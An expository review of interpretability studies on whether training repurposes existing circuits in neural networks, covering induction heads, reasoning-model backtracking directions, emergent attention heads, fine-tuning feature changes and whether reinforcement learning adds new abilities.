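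A network could reuse parts formed on artificial data even if that data didn't help much, because it might soon have built the same parts anyway. Stern and colleagues have more direct evidence against lasting reuse. They gave some models the same vocabulary in both stages of training so that they could keep measuring performance on the early data. These models started to get worse at predicting automata, brackets and computer code as soon as training on natural text began. Mixing the early data into every batch throughout training prevented this.

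They infer that natural text gradually overwrites what the first stage taught. That is plausible, but a head can also lose its old use by acquiring a new one, so a model that has forgotten brackets may still use its bracket heads for English. Researchers have to track individual components across the switch to natural text to tell which explanation is right.

### Following one circuit across the switch

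In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) did this for the induction circuit. Suppose a text contains "a b c" and later "a b". A previous-token head marks the position of "c" with the information that "b" came before it. When "b" appears again, an induction head in a later layer finds this mark, attends to "c" and copies it as the prediction. The circuit matches tokens by identity, not meaning.

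The researchers trained models, called donors, on English, German, Turkish, crossing brackets, or English with every word replaced by its part of speech. They then reset the embeddings and output layer and trained the models on different English text with a new tokenizer. After 10 million words, the best English donor had a perplexity 45% lower than a model without the initial training. The reduction was 35% for the best German donor and 37% for the best Turkish donor, so most of the benefit did not come from knowing English. It was 20% for parts of speech and 11% for brackets.

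To test whether the English stage reused the donors' heads, Fittschen and colleagues repeated that stage three times from the same donor, changing the random embeddings, the tokenizer and the order of the data. The English and part-of-speech donors already had induction heads, and these reappeared in nearly the same positions each time, with Jaccard overlaps of 0.83 and 0.87. Three runs without a donor, all starting from the same random layers, had no induction heads in common. The overlap is therefore unlikely to result from the architecture favoring certain positions.

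The researchers also copied parts of the English donor into an otherwise random model. In the reverse experiment, they reset the same parts of the donor to random values. They then trained each model on 30 million words and measured how much of the donor's full advantage it had.

| Parts copied or reset | Advantage if only these are copied | Advantage left if these are reset |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
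| Six heads of the induction circuit | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and the six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |

The six heads help little without the first layer, because its MLP writes a signal that the previous-token heads need. With that layer, the six heads account for most of the advantage, and six random heads from the same layers are much less effective. The researchers also built the circuit by hand, setting its weights from measurements of the donor rather than copying the donor's weights. This version had 102% of the donor's advantage. The benefit therefore came from what the circuit does, not from knowledge of language stored in its weights.

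This is unusually strong evidence that later training can use a circuit that formed earlier, but the circuit's function had hardly changed. Fittschen and colleagues identified the heads using sequences of random tokens, so even the donor's induction heads worked on any tokens. Judged by their behavior at the earlier checkpoint, the heads were already general-purpose, and English words were another kind of input.

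The network did not need the inherited circuit either. A model with no first stage formed induction heads between about 15 and 30 million words into the English stage, and most of the donor's lead disappeared as they formed. After 300 million words, the English donor's perplexity was only about 1% lower than that of a model with no first stage. Someone who inspected the donor could have predicted that the next model would acquire induction heads early, but would have been wrong to expect a model without the donor's circuit not to acquire them.

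The donor trained on crossing brackets, by contrast, had no induction heads to pass on, and its advantage peaked before any model had formed them. A small advantage, about 3%, remained after 300 million words, and by then the bracket donor was doing better than the English one. Fittschen and colleagues do not identify the mechanism behind this remaining advantage. The timing may also explain why the copying language failed in Hu and colleagues' experiments, even though induction circuits perform copying. Hu and colleagues' models trained on more English than the models in Fittschen and colleagues' longest runs, so any head start in copying could have disappeared by the end.

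### Is it still the same part?

An attention head keeps its position in the network as training continues, but its weights could change until it does something else entirely. Position alone is therefore poor evidence that it is still the same part. The evidence is stronger if the head performs the same operation before and after the switch to new data, and if that operation would probably have formed elsewhere in the network without the earlier training.

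The induction heads meet both conditions, although they stopped working for a time after the switch. The model had to form them again with its new embeddings, and it did so in the same positions as in the donor and earlier than a new model would have. It seems reasonable to call them the same heads, just as feathers still count as an exaptation for flight despite their later adaptations.

It is harder to tell whether English training reused the bracket heads' operations or replaced them. Hu and colleagues showed that the same half of the heads mattered for brackets and later for English, but not what any of those heads did at either stage. To test for reuse, researchers could put the weights from the end of the bracket stage back into those heads in the English model, much as Gupta and colleagues restored a base model's weights to test caving. If the model still predicted English well, the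 heads' earlier weights would be enough for English. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the layers around the heads would have adapted to the heads' later weights.

### Frozen language models on other tasks

Researchers can avoid this problem by freezing the old weights and training only new parts around them. A frozen head cannot change its operation, so any new use must come from new inputs or new uses of its output. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers started an image classifier with weights from BERT, an older language model trained on text. This classifier did better than one trained from scratch, and the text-trained layers still helped when frozen.

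In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) tried to identify individual attention heads that transfer in this way, and calls them "exapted". The experiments used six layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B, which contain 192 heads. Bektursun says the weights were trained only on text, but the Google page the paper cites describes Gemma 4 as multimodal. This discrepancy makes the model's training history less certain, though it matters less because the tasks did not use photographs or speech.

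Bektursun first measured how strongly each head attended to matching words in 95 English sentences, and 38 heads scored at least 1.5 times the average. Next, a small trainable interface connected the frozen layers to four tasks without language: copying strings of bits, recalling associated items, running a simple cellular automaton and adding binary numbers. Bektursun then ablated each head in turn. A head counted as exapted if it was among the 38 and was also one of the two most damaging to remove on at least one task. Four heads qualified. The probability that four heads chosen at random would all be among the 38 is

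C(38, 4) / C(192, 4) = (38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (192 × 191 × 190 × 189) ≈ 0.0013

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. This figure overstates the evidence, because belonging to the 38 was part of the definition. The ablations had actually picked out five heads, and the fifth ranked only 114th for matching words. Bektursun also gives the probability that at least four of five random heads would be among the 38, which is about 0.006. A separate correction, for the freedom to choose between several scores and cutoffs, gives 0.013, but it too leaves out the fifth head. The overlap is probably not due to chance alone. Three of the four heads are in the same layer, however, so both rankings may partly reflect the importance of that layer.

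Bektursun connected a single frozen layer of Gemma to trainable networks that chose the actions of a simulated robot that had to move cubes. Over three training runs, the robot succeeded 60% of the time on average, compared with about 1% when the frozen layer had random weights. Two runs reached 96% and 88% at their best, while the third collapsed to 0%. A published method for the same task succeeds 74% of the time.

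In one of the successful runs, ablating one of the four exapted heads lowered the number of successes in 30 attempts from 19 to 3. Ablating a control head with a low word-matching score lowered it only to 14, so the fall was 3.2 times as large for the exapted head. That ratio was the highest of five training runs and well above their average of 1.82. Ablating the exapted head did more damage than ablating the control in all five runs, so the direction of the effect seems fairly reliable.

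The choice of control also made the head look more special than it is. Ablating an average head in that layer lowered success by 25.9 points, compared with 16.7 for the control and 53.3 for the exapted head. Ablating any one of three other heads lowered success even more. Within the layer, ablating heads with higher word-matching scores tended to lower success less, the opposite of what one would expect if word matching made a head useful to the robot.

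Bektursun reports other negative results. The four exapted heads could not do any of the four simpler tasks by themselves, and ablating all four raised the error rate on recalling associated items only from 5% to 7%. On a test with two types of nested brackets, the frozen English-trained layers made about 25 times as many errors as a small transformer trained from scratch, even though training on brackets may prepare a model for English. In another robot task, text-trained weights succeeded 97% of the time, but random weights succeeded 87% of the time, so most of that success did not require anything learned from text.

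The robot experiments make it likely that layers trained on language can help control a robot, at least in some runs, but they are much weaker evidence that individual heads have been repurposed. Copying bits is close to matching words, so on that task the heads may be general-purpose components with new input. Moving cubes looks more like a new use, but Bektursun leaves open whether the head does the same thing there as in text. Activation patching, which copies a head's output from one run into another, could help answer this. On the simpler tasks, patching a single head never transferred the right answer. For the robot, researchers would need to vary one fact at a time, such as the position of a cube, and test whether the head's output contains that information.

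## What does training for reasoning change inside a base model?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers make one by training a base model further, so researchers can directly compare the model before and after the change. The further training may be reinforcement learning, distillation from a stronger reasoning model, or both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have used distillation to produce highly capable models from as few as 1,000 of a stronger model's answers.

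One visible result of training for reasoning is backtracking, in which the model stops partway through its working, often with the word "Wait", and tries another approach. If the training mostly repurposes existing parts, the base model should already contain something that later causes backtracking.

### A backtracking direction in the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for such a part in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They compared it with a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made from it by distillation, using answers from its much larger model R1. The distilled model worked through 300 problems, and another language model, GPT-4o, labelled the sentences where it backtracked. The base model and the distilled model then both read these texts while the researchers recorded the residual stream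 at layer 10. For each model they calculated a steering vector:

v = average activation shortly before backtracking − average activation overall

"Shortly before" means about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking starts, which is usually near the beginning of the previous sentence. Vectors from this window caused more backtracking than vectors from the backtracking itself.

The two models' vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Random directions in a space this large would almost always score within 0.05 of zero. But the distilled model started from the base model's weights, so the two might have similar vectors for any kind of sentence. Comparing their vectors for an unrelated kind of sentence would show whether 0.74 is unusual.

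The steering results are stronger evidence. Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model's activations made the distilled model backtrack more, about as much as adding its own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The direction was therefore already present in the base model, but it caused backtracking only after distillation.

Ward and colleagues tried five other interventions on the distilled model. They added its average activation, added random noise, amplified its existing activations, and added vectors for two other kinds of sentence (those that make deductions and those that set up the problem). The backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect than any of these. But random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often while its text stayed coherent, so some backtracking may be a general response to disturbed activations.

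To test whether the vector simply makes the word "Wait" more likely, the researchers applied the model's output layer directly to it. They found that the base model's layer-10 vector does not favour such words. Vectors from later layers do, but they are worse at causing backtracking.

The researchers measured backtracking roughly, by counting how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm". GPT-4o judged that 63% of the sentences flagged by a similar keyword check were backtracking without steering, but only 48% were under the strongest steering they checked, so the word count probably exaggerates the effect of steering. When the researchers read flagged sentences themselves, they judged a higher share, about 83%, to be genuine backtracking.

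The study covers one pair of models, and the direction explains only part of the behaviour. The direction is often active when no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. Steering with it has little effect at low strengths. Ward and colleagues suspect that several directions together trigger backtracking. They present their result as proof that such a direction exists, not as a full account of the mechanism.

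### What was the direction for?

Researchers would also need to know the direction's earlier use to call this repurposing, and Ward and colleagues do not show it. They suggest that the direction represents something more abstract than backtracking, but do not say what.

It might be confidence. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion weights, one of them another DeepSeek distillation. Whenever a model proposed an answer, the researchers added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the probability of each digit. They then subtracted the average activation for 100 low-confidence answers from the average for 100 high-confidence ones.

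In the distilled model, adding this confidence vector just after a proposed answer lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 40 points. The researchers also calculated a second vector from the difference between answers where a model stopped and answers where it carried on. The second vector was almost at right angles to the confidence vector but had about the same effect on backtracking. At least two very different directions can therefore control the behaviour, which fits the suspicion that several contribute.

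Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a related direction in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They derived it from conversations in which a player has to guess a hidden rule, by comparing activations just before and just after the player satisfies the rule. On competition maths problems, steering the model towards the "failing" end of this direction caused backtracking, and steering towards the "succeeding" end suppressed it.

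Neither study establishes when its direction formed. Cheng and colleagues studied only finished reasoning models, and Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey leave open whether theirs comes from pretraining or post-training. A direct test would compare a confidence vector derived from the base version of Llama with Ward and colleagues' vector. If the two matched, and the vector also changed the base model's stated confidence, researchers would know the direction's earlier use and have a much stronger case for repurposing.

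### Can a base model reason if another model decides when?

Ward and colleagues put a piece of the base model into a reasoning model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) did roughly the reverse in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They suspected that base models can already perform the operations of reasoning, such as checking a result or splitting up a problem, and that training mainly teaches them when to use each one. If so, a base model should reason well when something else makes that choice for it.

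They studied nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model made from it. Four of the reasoning models came from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model (the Open-Reasoner-Zero series). Four were DeepSeek distillations, including the Llama model that Ward and colleagues used. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

Venhoff and colleagues first sorted each reasoning model's sentences into categories. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a fixed list. The list can contain many thousands of features, but they used only 5 to 15 per model so that each feature would cover a broad type of reasoning step. A language model then named the categories, such as "Problem Decomposition"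 and "Answer Declaration".

Next, the researchers trained a steering vector for each category. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's working and noted every token that differed from the one the base model would have produced. They assigned each of these tokens to a category, then adjusted that category's vector until adding it made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token. At the same time, they trained a small extra network to set how strongly to apply the vector.

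Finally, they combined the two models into a hybrid. The base model writes the answer while the reasoning model follows along. If both would choose the same next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model chooses the token. The score is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

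gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Three of the reasoning models have the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which solves about 69% of the GSM8K school maths problems. The model trained only by reinforcement learning solves 97.2%, and its hybrid solves 95.5%:

(95.5 − 69.5) / (97.2 − 69.5) ≈ 94%

The distilled model does equally well, at 97.6%, but its hybrid solves only 78.4%:

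(78.4 − 69.4) / (97.6 − 69.4) ≈ 32%

The contrast also holds on two sets of harder competition problems.

| Reasoning model made from Qwen2.5-32B | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Both (QwQ-32B) | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

The four reinforcement-learning pairs recovered about 76% of the gap on average across all sizes and all three tests. The four distilled pairs recovered an average of 8.5% on the same tests. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distilled pairs, but they average over only GSM8K and MATH500.

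High recovery percentages are easier to reach when the gap is small. The smallest reinforcement-learning pair recovered 95% on MATH500, but reinforcement learning had improved that model by only nine points. The 32B hybrid recovered 60% on the same benchmark, a much larger gain of about 21 points.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In two reinforcement-learning pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20% to 28%, and replacing the trained vectors with random ones left the hybrid worse than the base model. A dozen or so vectors, applied to 5% to 12% of tokens, also have little room to store answers, so most of the ability to solve the problems must come from the base model.

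The base model gets a lot of help, though, because the reasoning model determines at every token whether to apply a vector and which one. The comparison also gave the reasoning models an instruction to reason step by step, while the base models and hybrids received only the question. Some of the recovery may therefore come from vectors that do no more than this instruction would. Giving the base model the same instruction would show how much of the gap remains without the vectors.

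### Does distillation install new mechanisms?

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation installs new ones. They argue that a steering vector can only bring out what a base model is able to do, so low recovery means that the base model lacks the operation. They acknowledge that their method may instead have failed to find good vectors for the distilled models.

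Some of their own data support this. In the 14B distilled pair, at least 99% of the steering on GSM8K and MATH500 used just two categories, "Problem Restatement" and "Metacognitive Markers" (remarks about the reasoning itself). Restating the problem is unlikely to help a model much, whether or not it has the other operations it needs. The distilled models also write less like their base models, so the vectors had to reproduce DeepSeek's writing style as well as its reasoning, and their hybrids needed steering on 12% to 24% of tokens.

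Recovery among the distilled pairs also depended on model size. The two smallest pairs recovered nothing on average, while the 14B and 32B pairs each recovered a little under 20%. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models already have more of the teacher's operations. If they are right, the same distillation data could teach a small model a new operation but only elicit an existing one in a large model.

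Three other studies compare distilled models with their relatives. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) identified neurons that matter for reasoning in a small Qwen maths model, then amplified the same neurons in a related DeepSeek distillation. The distilled model's reasoning improved, which suggests that it still uses some of the same mechanisms. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and from its distilled version. In both models, removing early and middle layers did the most damage to performance on GSM8K. This is weaker evidence of reuse, since distillation could have built new circuits within those layers. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models, like their teachers, explore alternatives and verify results more than their base models do. The behaviour evidently comes from the teacher, but the student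 could produce it using existing circuits or new ones.

Distillation and reinforcement learning seem to change models differently, since the 32B comparison used the same base model for both and the difference was large. It is plausible that distillation installs new mechanisms, but that claim is less well supported.

Venhoff and colleagues studied the same Llama pair as Ward and colleagues, and the two studies agree on the base model. Ward and colleagues could not make it backtrack, and Venhoff and colleagues recovered almost none of its gap (between −5.5% and 1.2%) by steering it. This result also appears to conflict with Ward and colleagues' finding that a distilled model repurposes an old direction, but that finding came from steering the distilled model.

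Both results make sense if distillation left the base model's direction largely in place and changed the later layers, which now respond to it by starting another attempt. The biological equivalent would be a gene that acquires a switch activated by a protein the cell already makes.

The response may not be entirely new either. A base model's training data will include plenty of text in which someone writes "Wait" and reconsiders. One of Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids, built on the 32B base model with vectors from reinforcement learning, rejected its first result as too low, tried other values and reached the right answer. If the Llama base model has similar abilities, distillation may only have connected them to the direction, which would be recombination. Researchers could test this by restoring the base model's weights in the distilled model's later layers, a few layers at a time, and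 checking when steering stops causing backtracking.

### Are "emergent" heads new?

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that become important through training. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model that already follows instructions, and trained copies of it on worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. They also examined a DeepSeek distillation of the same size. For each model, they estimated how much every connection between components affects the model's output on competition problems, and kept the strongest connections as the circuit. The original model's circuit contained 56 heads. They call a head emergent if it is in a trained model's circuit but not in the original's.

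| Training | Emergent heads |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation | 32 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same set of problems | 19 |
| Reinforcement learning on GSM8K | 20 |

After distillation, the circuit still included about two thirds of the original attention heads and all the original MLP blocks.

Park and colleagues also mapped the circuit every 100 training steps. When the model learned by imitation, the circuit gained heads steadily, with about half in place by step 100, and most heads that joined stayed to the end. Under reinforcement learning, fewer heads joined, and many later dropped out as the reward rose and fell. The researchers interpret this as a search, in which training adds heads to the circuit and keeps those that raise the reward.

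This fits Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning changes less, but the difference has other possible causes. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 40 times lower in the main reinforcement-learning run than in the imitation run. That can't be the whole explanation, because a small Llama model trained by reinforcement learning at an even lower rate gained many emergent heads, much as it would under imitation. Park and colleagues suggest that this model started out weaker at maths and had more to learn. The number of emergent heads may therefore depend on the starting model as well as the type of training.

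A head that appears only in the reasoning model's circuit may have done the same thing in the original model and become important enough to pass the cutoff only after training. The comparison also used different texts for each model. The original model's circuit came from answers that open like "To determine the molecular", and the reasoning model's from answers that open like "Okay, so I have this problem". *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that changing the first word of an answer, such as from "Okay" to "To", can switch a model between backtracking and working straight through. Some heads may therefore have appeared in the circuit because the text changed. Running both models on both kinds of opening would separate the effect of the text from the effect of training.

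Park and colleagues' own results include a case where heads join a circuit without any training. Qwen3-8B can reason at length or answer directly, depending on a marker in the prompt. Its circuit for answering directly contained many heads that were missing from its circuit for reasoning, even though both modes use the same weights. By the same definition, those heads would count as emergent.

To test whether emergent heads cause better reasoning, Park and colleagues ablated about five to ten of them at a time. They also ablated heads that appear only in the original model's circuit. They tested the models on two years of the AIME maths competition, the easier AMC competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

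| Distilled model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, intact | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, without emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, without original-only heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B, intact | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, without emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem, and the fall on the 2025 test is three. On GPQA and AMC, ablating the original-only heads lowered scores more than ablating the emergent ones. In the 7B model, scores rose on three of the four tests after the emergent heads were ablated, by four problems on AIME 2024. Either those heads were hurting performance or the tests are too small to measure their effect.

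The researchers replaced each head's output with zeros, which can harm a model in ways unrelated to reasoning. In the 1.5B model, they also tried replacing it with the head's average output. On AMC, ablating either the emergent heads or the original-only heads this way lowered accuracy from about 60% to about 50%, so the test did not distinguish the two groups.

There are also signs that the emergent heads already contributed to performance before the extra training. In the original 1.5B model, ablating heads that emerged in the distilled model lowered the AMC score from 38.5 to 35.6 and the AIME 2024 score from 13.3 to 9.0. The effect of the heads that emerged during reinforcement learning on GSM8K is harder to interpret. Amplifying them in the original model raised its score on a set of maths problems from 56.0 to 60.2, but halving their output instead raised it to 63.0.

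These results suggest that training recruits heads that already had some function. Training may have repurposed these heads, but a general-purpose head could also join the circuit without changing what it does. Park and colleagues compared which heads were important in each model. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would also need to know what the heads did before and after training.

### The amount of change depends on the measure

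If training mostly redirects existing parts, one might expect a model's activations to change little. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured this in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that already follows instructions. Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy for each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school maths (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. Chopra then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same test examples and compared their activations.

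Chopra measured the cosine similarity of their raw activations. Chopra also passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 features, trained on the original model, and compared which features were active and how strongly. These are the results at layer 22 of 26, near the end of the network.

| Task | Similarity of raw activations | Similarity of sparse features |
|---|---|---|
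| MultiNLI | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

By the first measure, fine-tuning hardly changed the model. By the second, it changed a great deal. The two are compatible, partly because a similarity of 0.96 is less close than it sounds. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by

√(2 − 2 × 0.96) ≈ 0.28

or 28% of their length. Sparse features can also exaggerate small changes, because each one is active only above a threshold. Suppose features A and B are equally active before training, and a small shift pushes B below its threshold and C above its own. The raw activations may barely differ, but the similarity of the features falls from 1 to 0.5.

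Some of the fall may also come from the autoencoder, which was trained on the original model and may describe a fine-tuned model less accurately even where the computation is the same. A useful control would be to add random noise to the original model's activations until their similarity falls to 0.96, then measure how far the similarity of the features falls. If it also fell to about 0.56, the low figure for MultiNLI would not indicate any particular reorganisation.

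Chopra goes further and suggests that fine-tuning repurposes features for computer code as general scaffolding, because fine-tuning disturbed these features even in tasks that involve no code. At layer 22, code features were four of the ten most disturbed features for MultiNLI and five of the twenty most disturbed for GSM8K. These counts are small, and a language model assigned the features to the code category from short descriptions. Chopra also did not test whether the code features cause the new behaviour, and a feature can change during training without contributing to what the model has learned. Ablating the code features in the fine-tuned model would be a first step.

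## When does training build new machinery instead?

Post-training starts from a model that already has many working components, so almost anything the model learns then is likely to involve some of them. The best evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis comes from networks trained from random weights, where researchers can save checkpoints from the beginning and watch a circuit appear.

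### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition works like a clock: on a 12-hour face, 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer solves such sums. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, summarises their finding that the network arranges its vectors for the numbers in a circle, then uses attention to do trigonometry with them.

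In the simplest version, the number a sits at the angle θ(a) = 360° × a / n on a clock with n numbers. The network can represent each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, and it can add two angles by multiplying these values:

cos(θ(a) + θ(b)) = cos θ(a) × cos θ(b) − sin θ(a) × sin θ(b)

On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

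A network trained only on modular addition first memorised the sums in its training data and got others wrong. A trigonometric circuit for computing the sums grew gradually during this period, but accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply only later, as the network discarded its memorised answers. No earlier circuit did anything similar, so this one was new. However, the network had nothing to reuse and had to build what it needed. The experiment shows that gradient descent can assemble a precise calculation from random weights, but not how often it does so in a model that already has useful parts.

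### How induction heads form

Induction heads form during ordinary language training, while the model is learning many other things. They rely on previous-token heads in an earlier layer to find what to copy. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, for example, the model learns to complete the name "Dursleys" because the name has already appeared. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) traces how this circuit forms.

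Barez and colleagues explain that early checkpoints base their predictions on how common tokens are and gain nothing from repetition. Induction heads then form abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models gain more than 75% of their final in-context learning, which is the ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change in the weights. Olsson and colleagues caution that the matching timing doesn't prove that induction heads are responsible for all of the models' in-context learning.

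The researchers therefore intervened in the circuit's formation by changing the architecture so that attention could match on the previous token as well as the current one, which normally requires a previous-token head. One-layer models, which otherwise never develop this kind of in-context learning, now developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier. A lack of previous-token information had been preventing or delaying the circuit's formation.

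The previous-token head might be an older part that the induction circuit reuses, or it might develop together with the induction head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a simplified transformer whose behaviour depends on 19 adjustable quantities. Only three grew large, and they formed an induction circuit, including the step that attends to the preceding item. When the researchers let only these three change, the circuit formed slightly faster, so it did not need the other 16 to change. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and Hill, 2024) held some activations fixed throughout training and identified three interacting subcircuits behind the abrupt change. If each subcircuit is of little use without the others, progress will be slow until all three partly work.

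Previous-token heads in a large language model could still have an earlier use, such as recognising two-word phrases. The induction circuit would then be part old and part new. Researchers could check this by ablating these heads at a checkpoint just before induction appears and seeing which predictions get worse.

The heads that introduce the ability may not be the ones that perform it later. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) measured how strongly each head attended to the token that induction requires, relative to attending equally to all positions, at successive checkpoints. In one model, OLMoE, the two strongest heads at formation scored 165 and 156 times this baseline, but only 3 times and 1 times by the end of training. Tracing only the final model's induction heads back through training would miss the heads that came first.

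### New heads on top of old ones

Muşat trained transformers on a task that extends induction to several steps. It resembles the puzzle "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", where the model must follow a chain of links. One transformer had 24 layers, each with a single attention head, and was trained on chains of four links.

The model improved slowly for 450 passes through the data. Then an induction circuit appeared abruptly in layers 14 and 21 and solved the first link. Soon afterwards, a head in layer 22 began to use this circuit, with slight adjustments, to solve the second. Heads in layers 23 and 24 later solved the third and fourth links, again using the earlier heads. The last head took much longer to appear, possibly because the existing circuit needed larger changes.

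Every ability after the first therefore used mostly old heads plus one new one, and it did not work until the new head formed.

### Circuits that compete and cooperate

An existing circuit can help a new one form or prevent it from forming. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports both effects in a two-layer transformer. Each prompt contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then another example of one of the characters, which the model had to label correctly.

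The model could match the new character to the one in the prompt and copy that character's label, which is in-context learning. Because each of the 12,800 kinds of character always had the same label in training, the model could also learn that label, then find it in the prompt and copy it. To find out which strategy a checkpoint used, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. A model that matches characters gives the swapped label, and a model that relies on what it learned in training gives the original one.

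The network first learned to match characters, then gradually switched to memory. Its second-layer heads copied labels under both strategies, while its first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, those checkpoints behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. The second-layer heads therefore became part of a different strategy without needing to change, because the first layer gave them different inputs. This is one of the clearest candidates for repurposing inside a network, although one could describe the heads broadly enough to count them as general-purpose, for example as copying whichever label the first layer marks.

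Sharing these heads made it easier to learn to match characters. On data that allowed only matching, a new network stopped improving for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had finished training on the original task. Second layers from a network that had only ever learned the memory strategy also helped, but only if that network had seen between about 10 and 32 million sequences. As with the first-stage training on artificial data, a component was most reusable before it became too specialised.

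But once the memory strategy had fully formed, the network did not learn to match characters, even on data that allowed it. Singh and colleagues describe the interaction with a simple loss, which in outline is

loss = (matching error + μ) × (memory error) + α × conflict

The two errors are multiplied, so reducing either lowers the loss. Both errors depend on some of the same parts, so progress on one strategy can aid the other, but the conflict term penalises having both first-layer mechanisms at once. If μ is above zero, perfect matching still leaves some loss, so memory eventually replaces matching even though matching is faster to learn. The model predicts that matching should last without this disadvantage. The researchers tested this by showing the identical image in both places in the prompt, which makes matching easier, and the network kept matching characters to the end of training.

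### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Whether reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model is disputed, and much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (its pass@100). Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem, and after training it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 1% to 50%, but its pass@100 falls from 63% to 50%.

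In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at maths, coding and image problems, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

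With enough attempts, a model will guess some answers correctly. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing doesn't explain the result on these problems. They also report that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this comparison covered only two problems.

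*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen maths model, always choosing its most likely token, solved only after reinforcement learning. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and nearly a quarter of its individual attempts succeeded. Much of the improvement from training was in the format of the answers. But 2,000 further training steps also raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient marking, which the study interprets as a modest gain in reasoning.

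These results describe behaviour and don't identify the circuits behind it. A rare success shows that the base model's weights can produce the right answer, but training could make that answer reliable either by strengthening the circuit that produced it or by building a better one.

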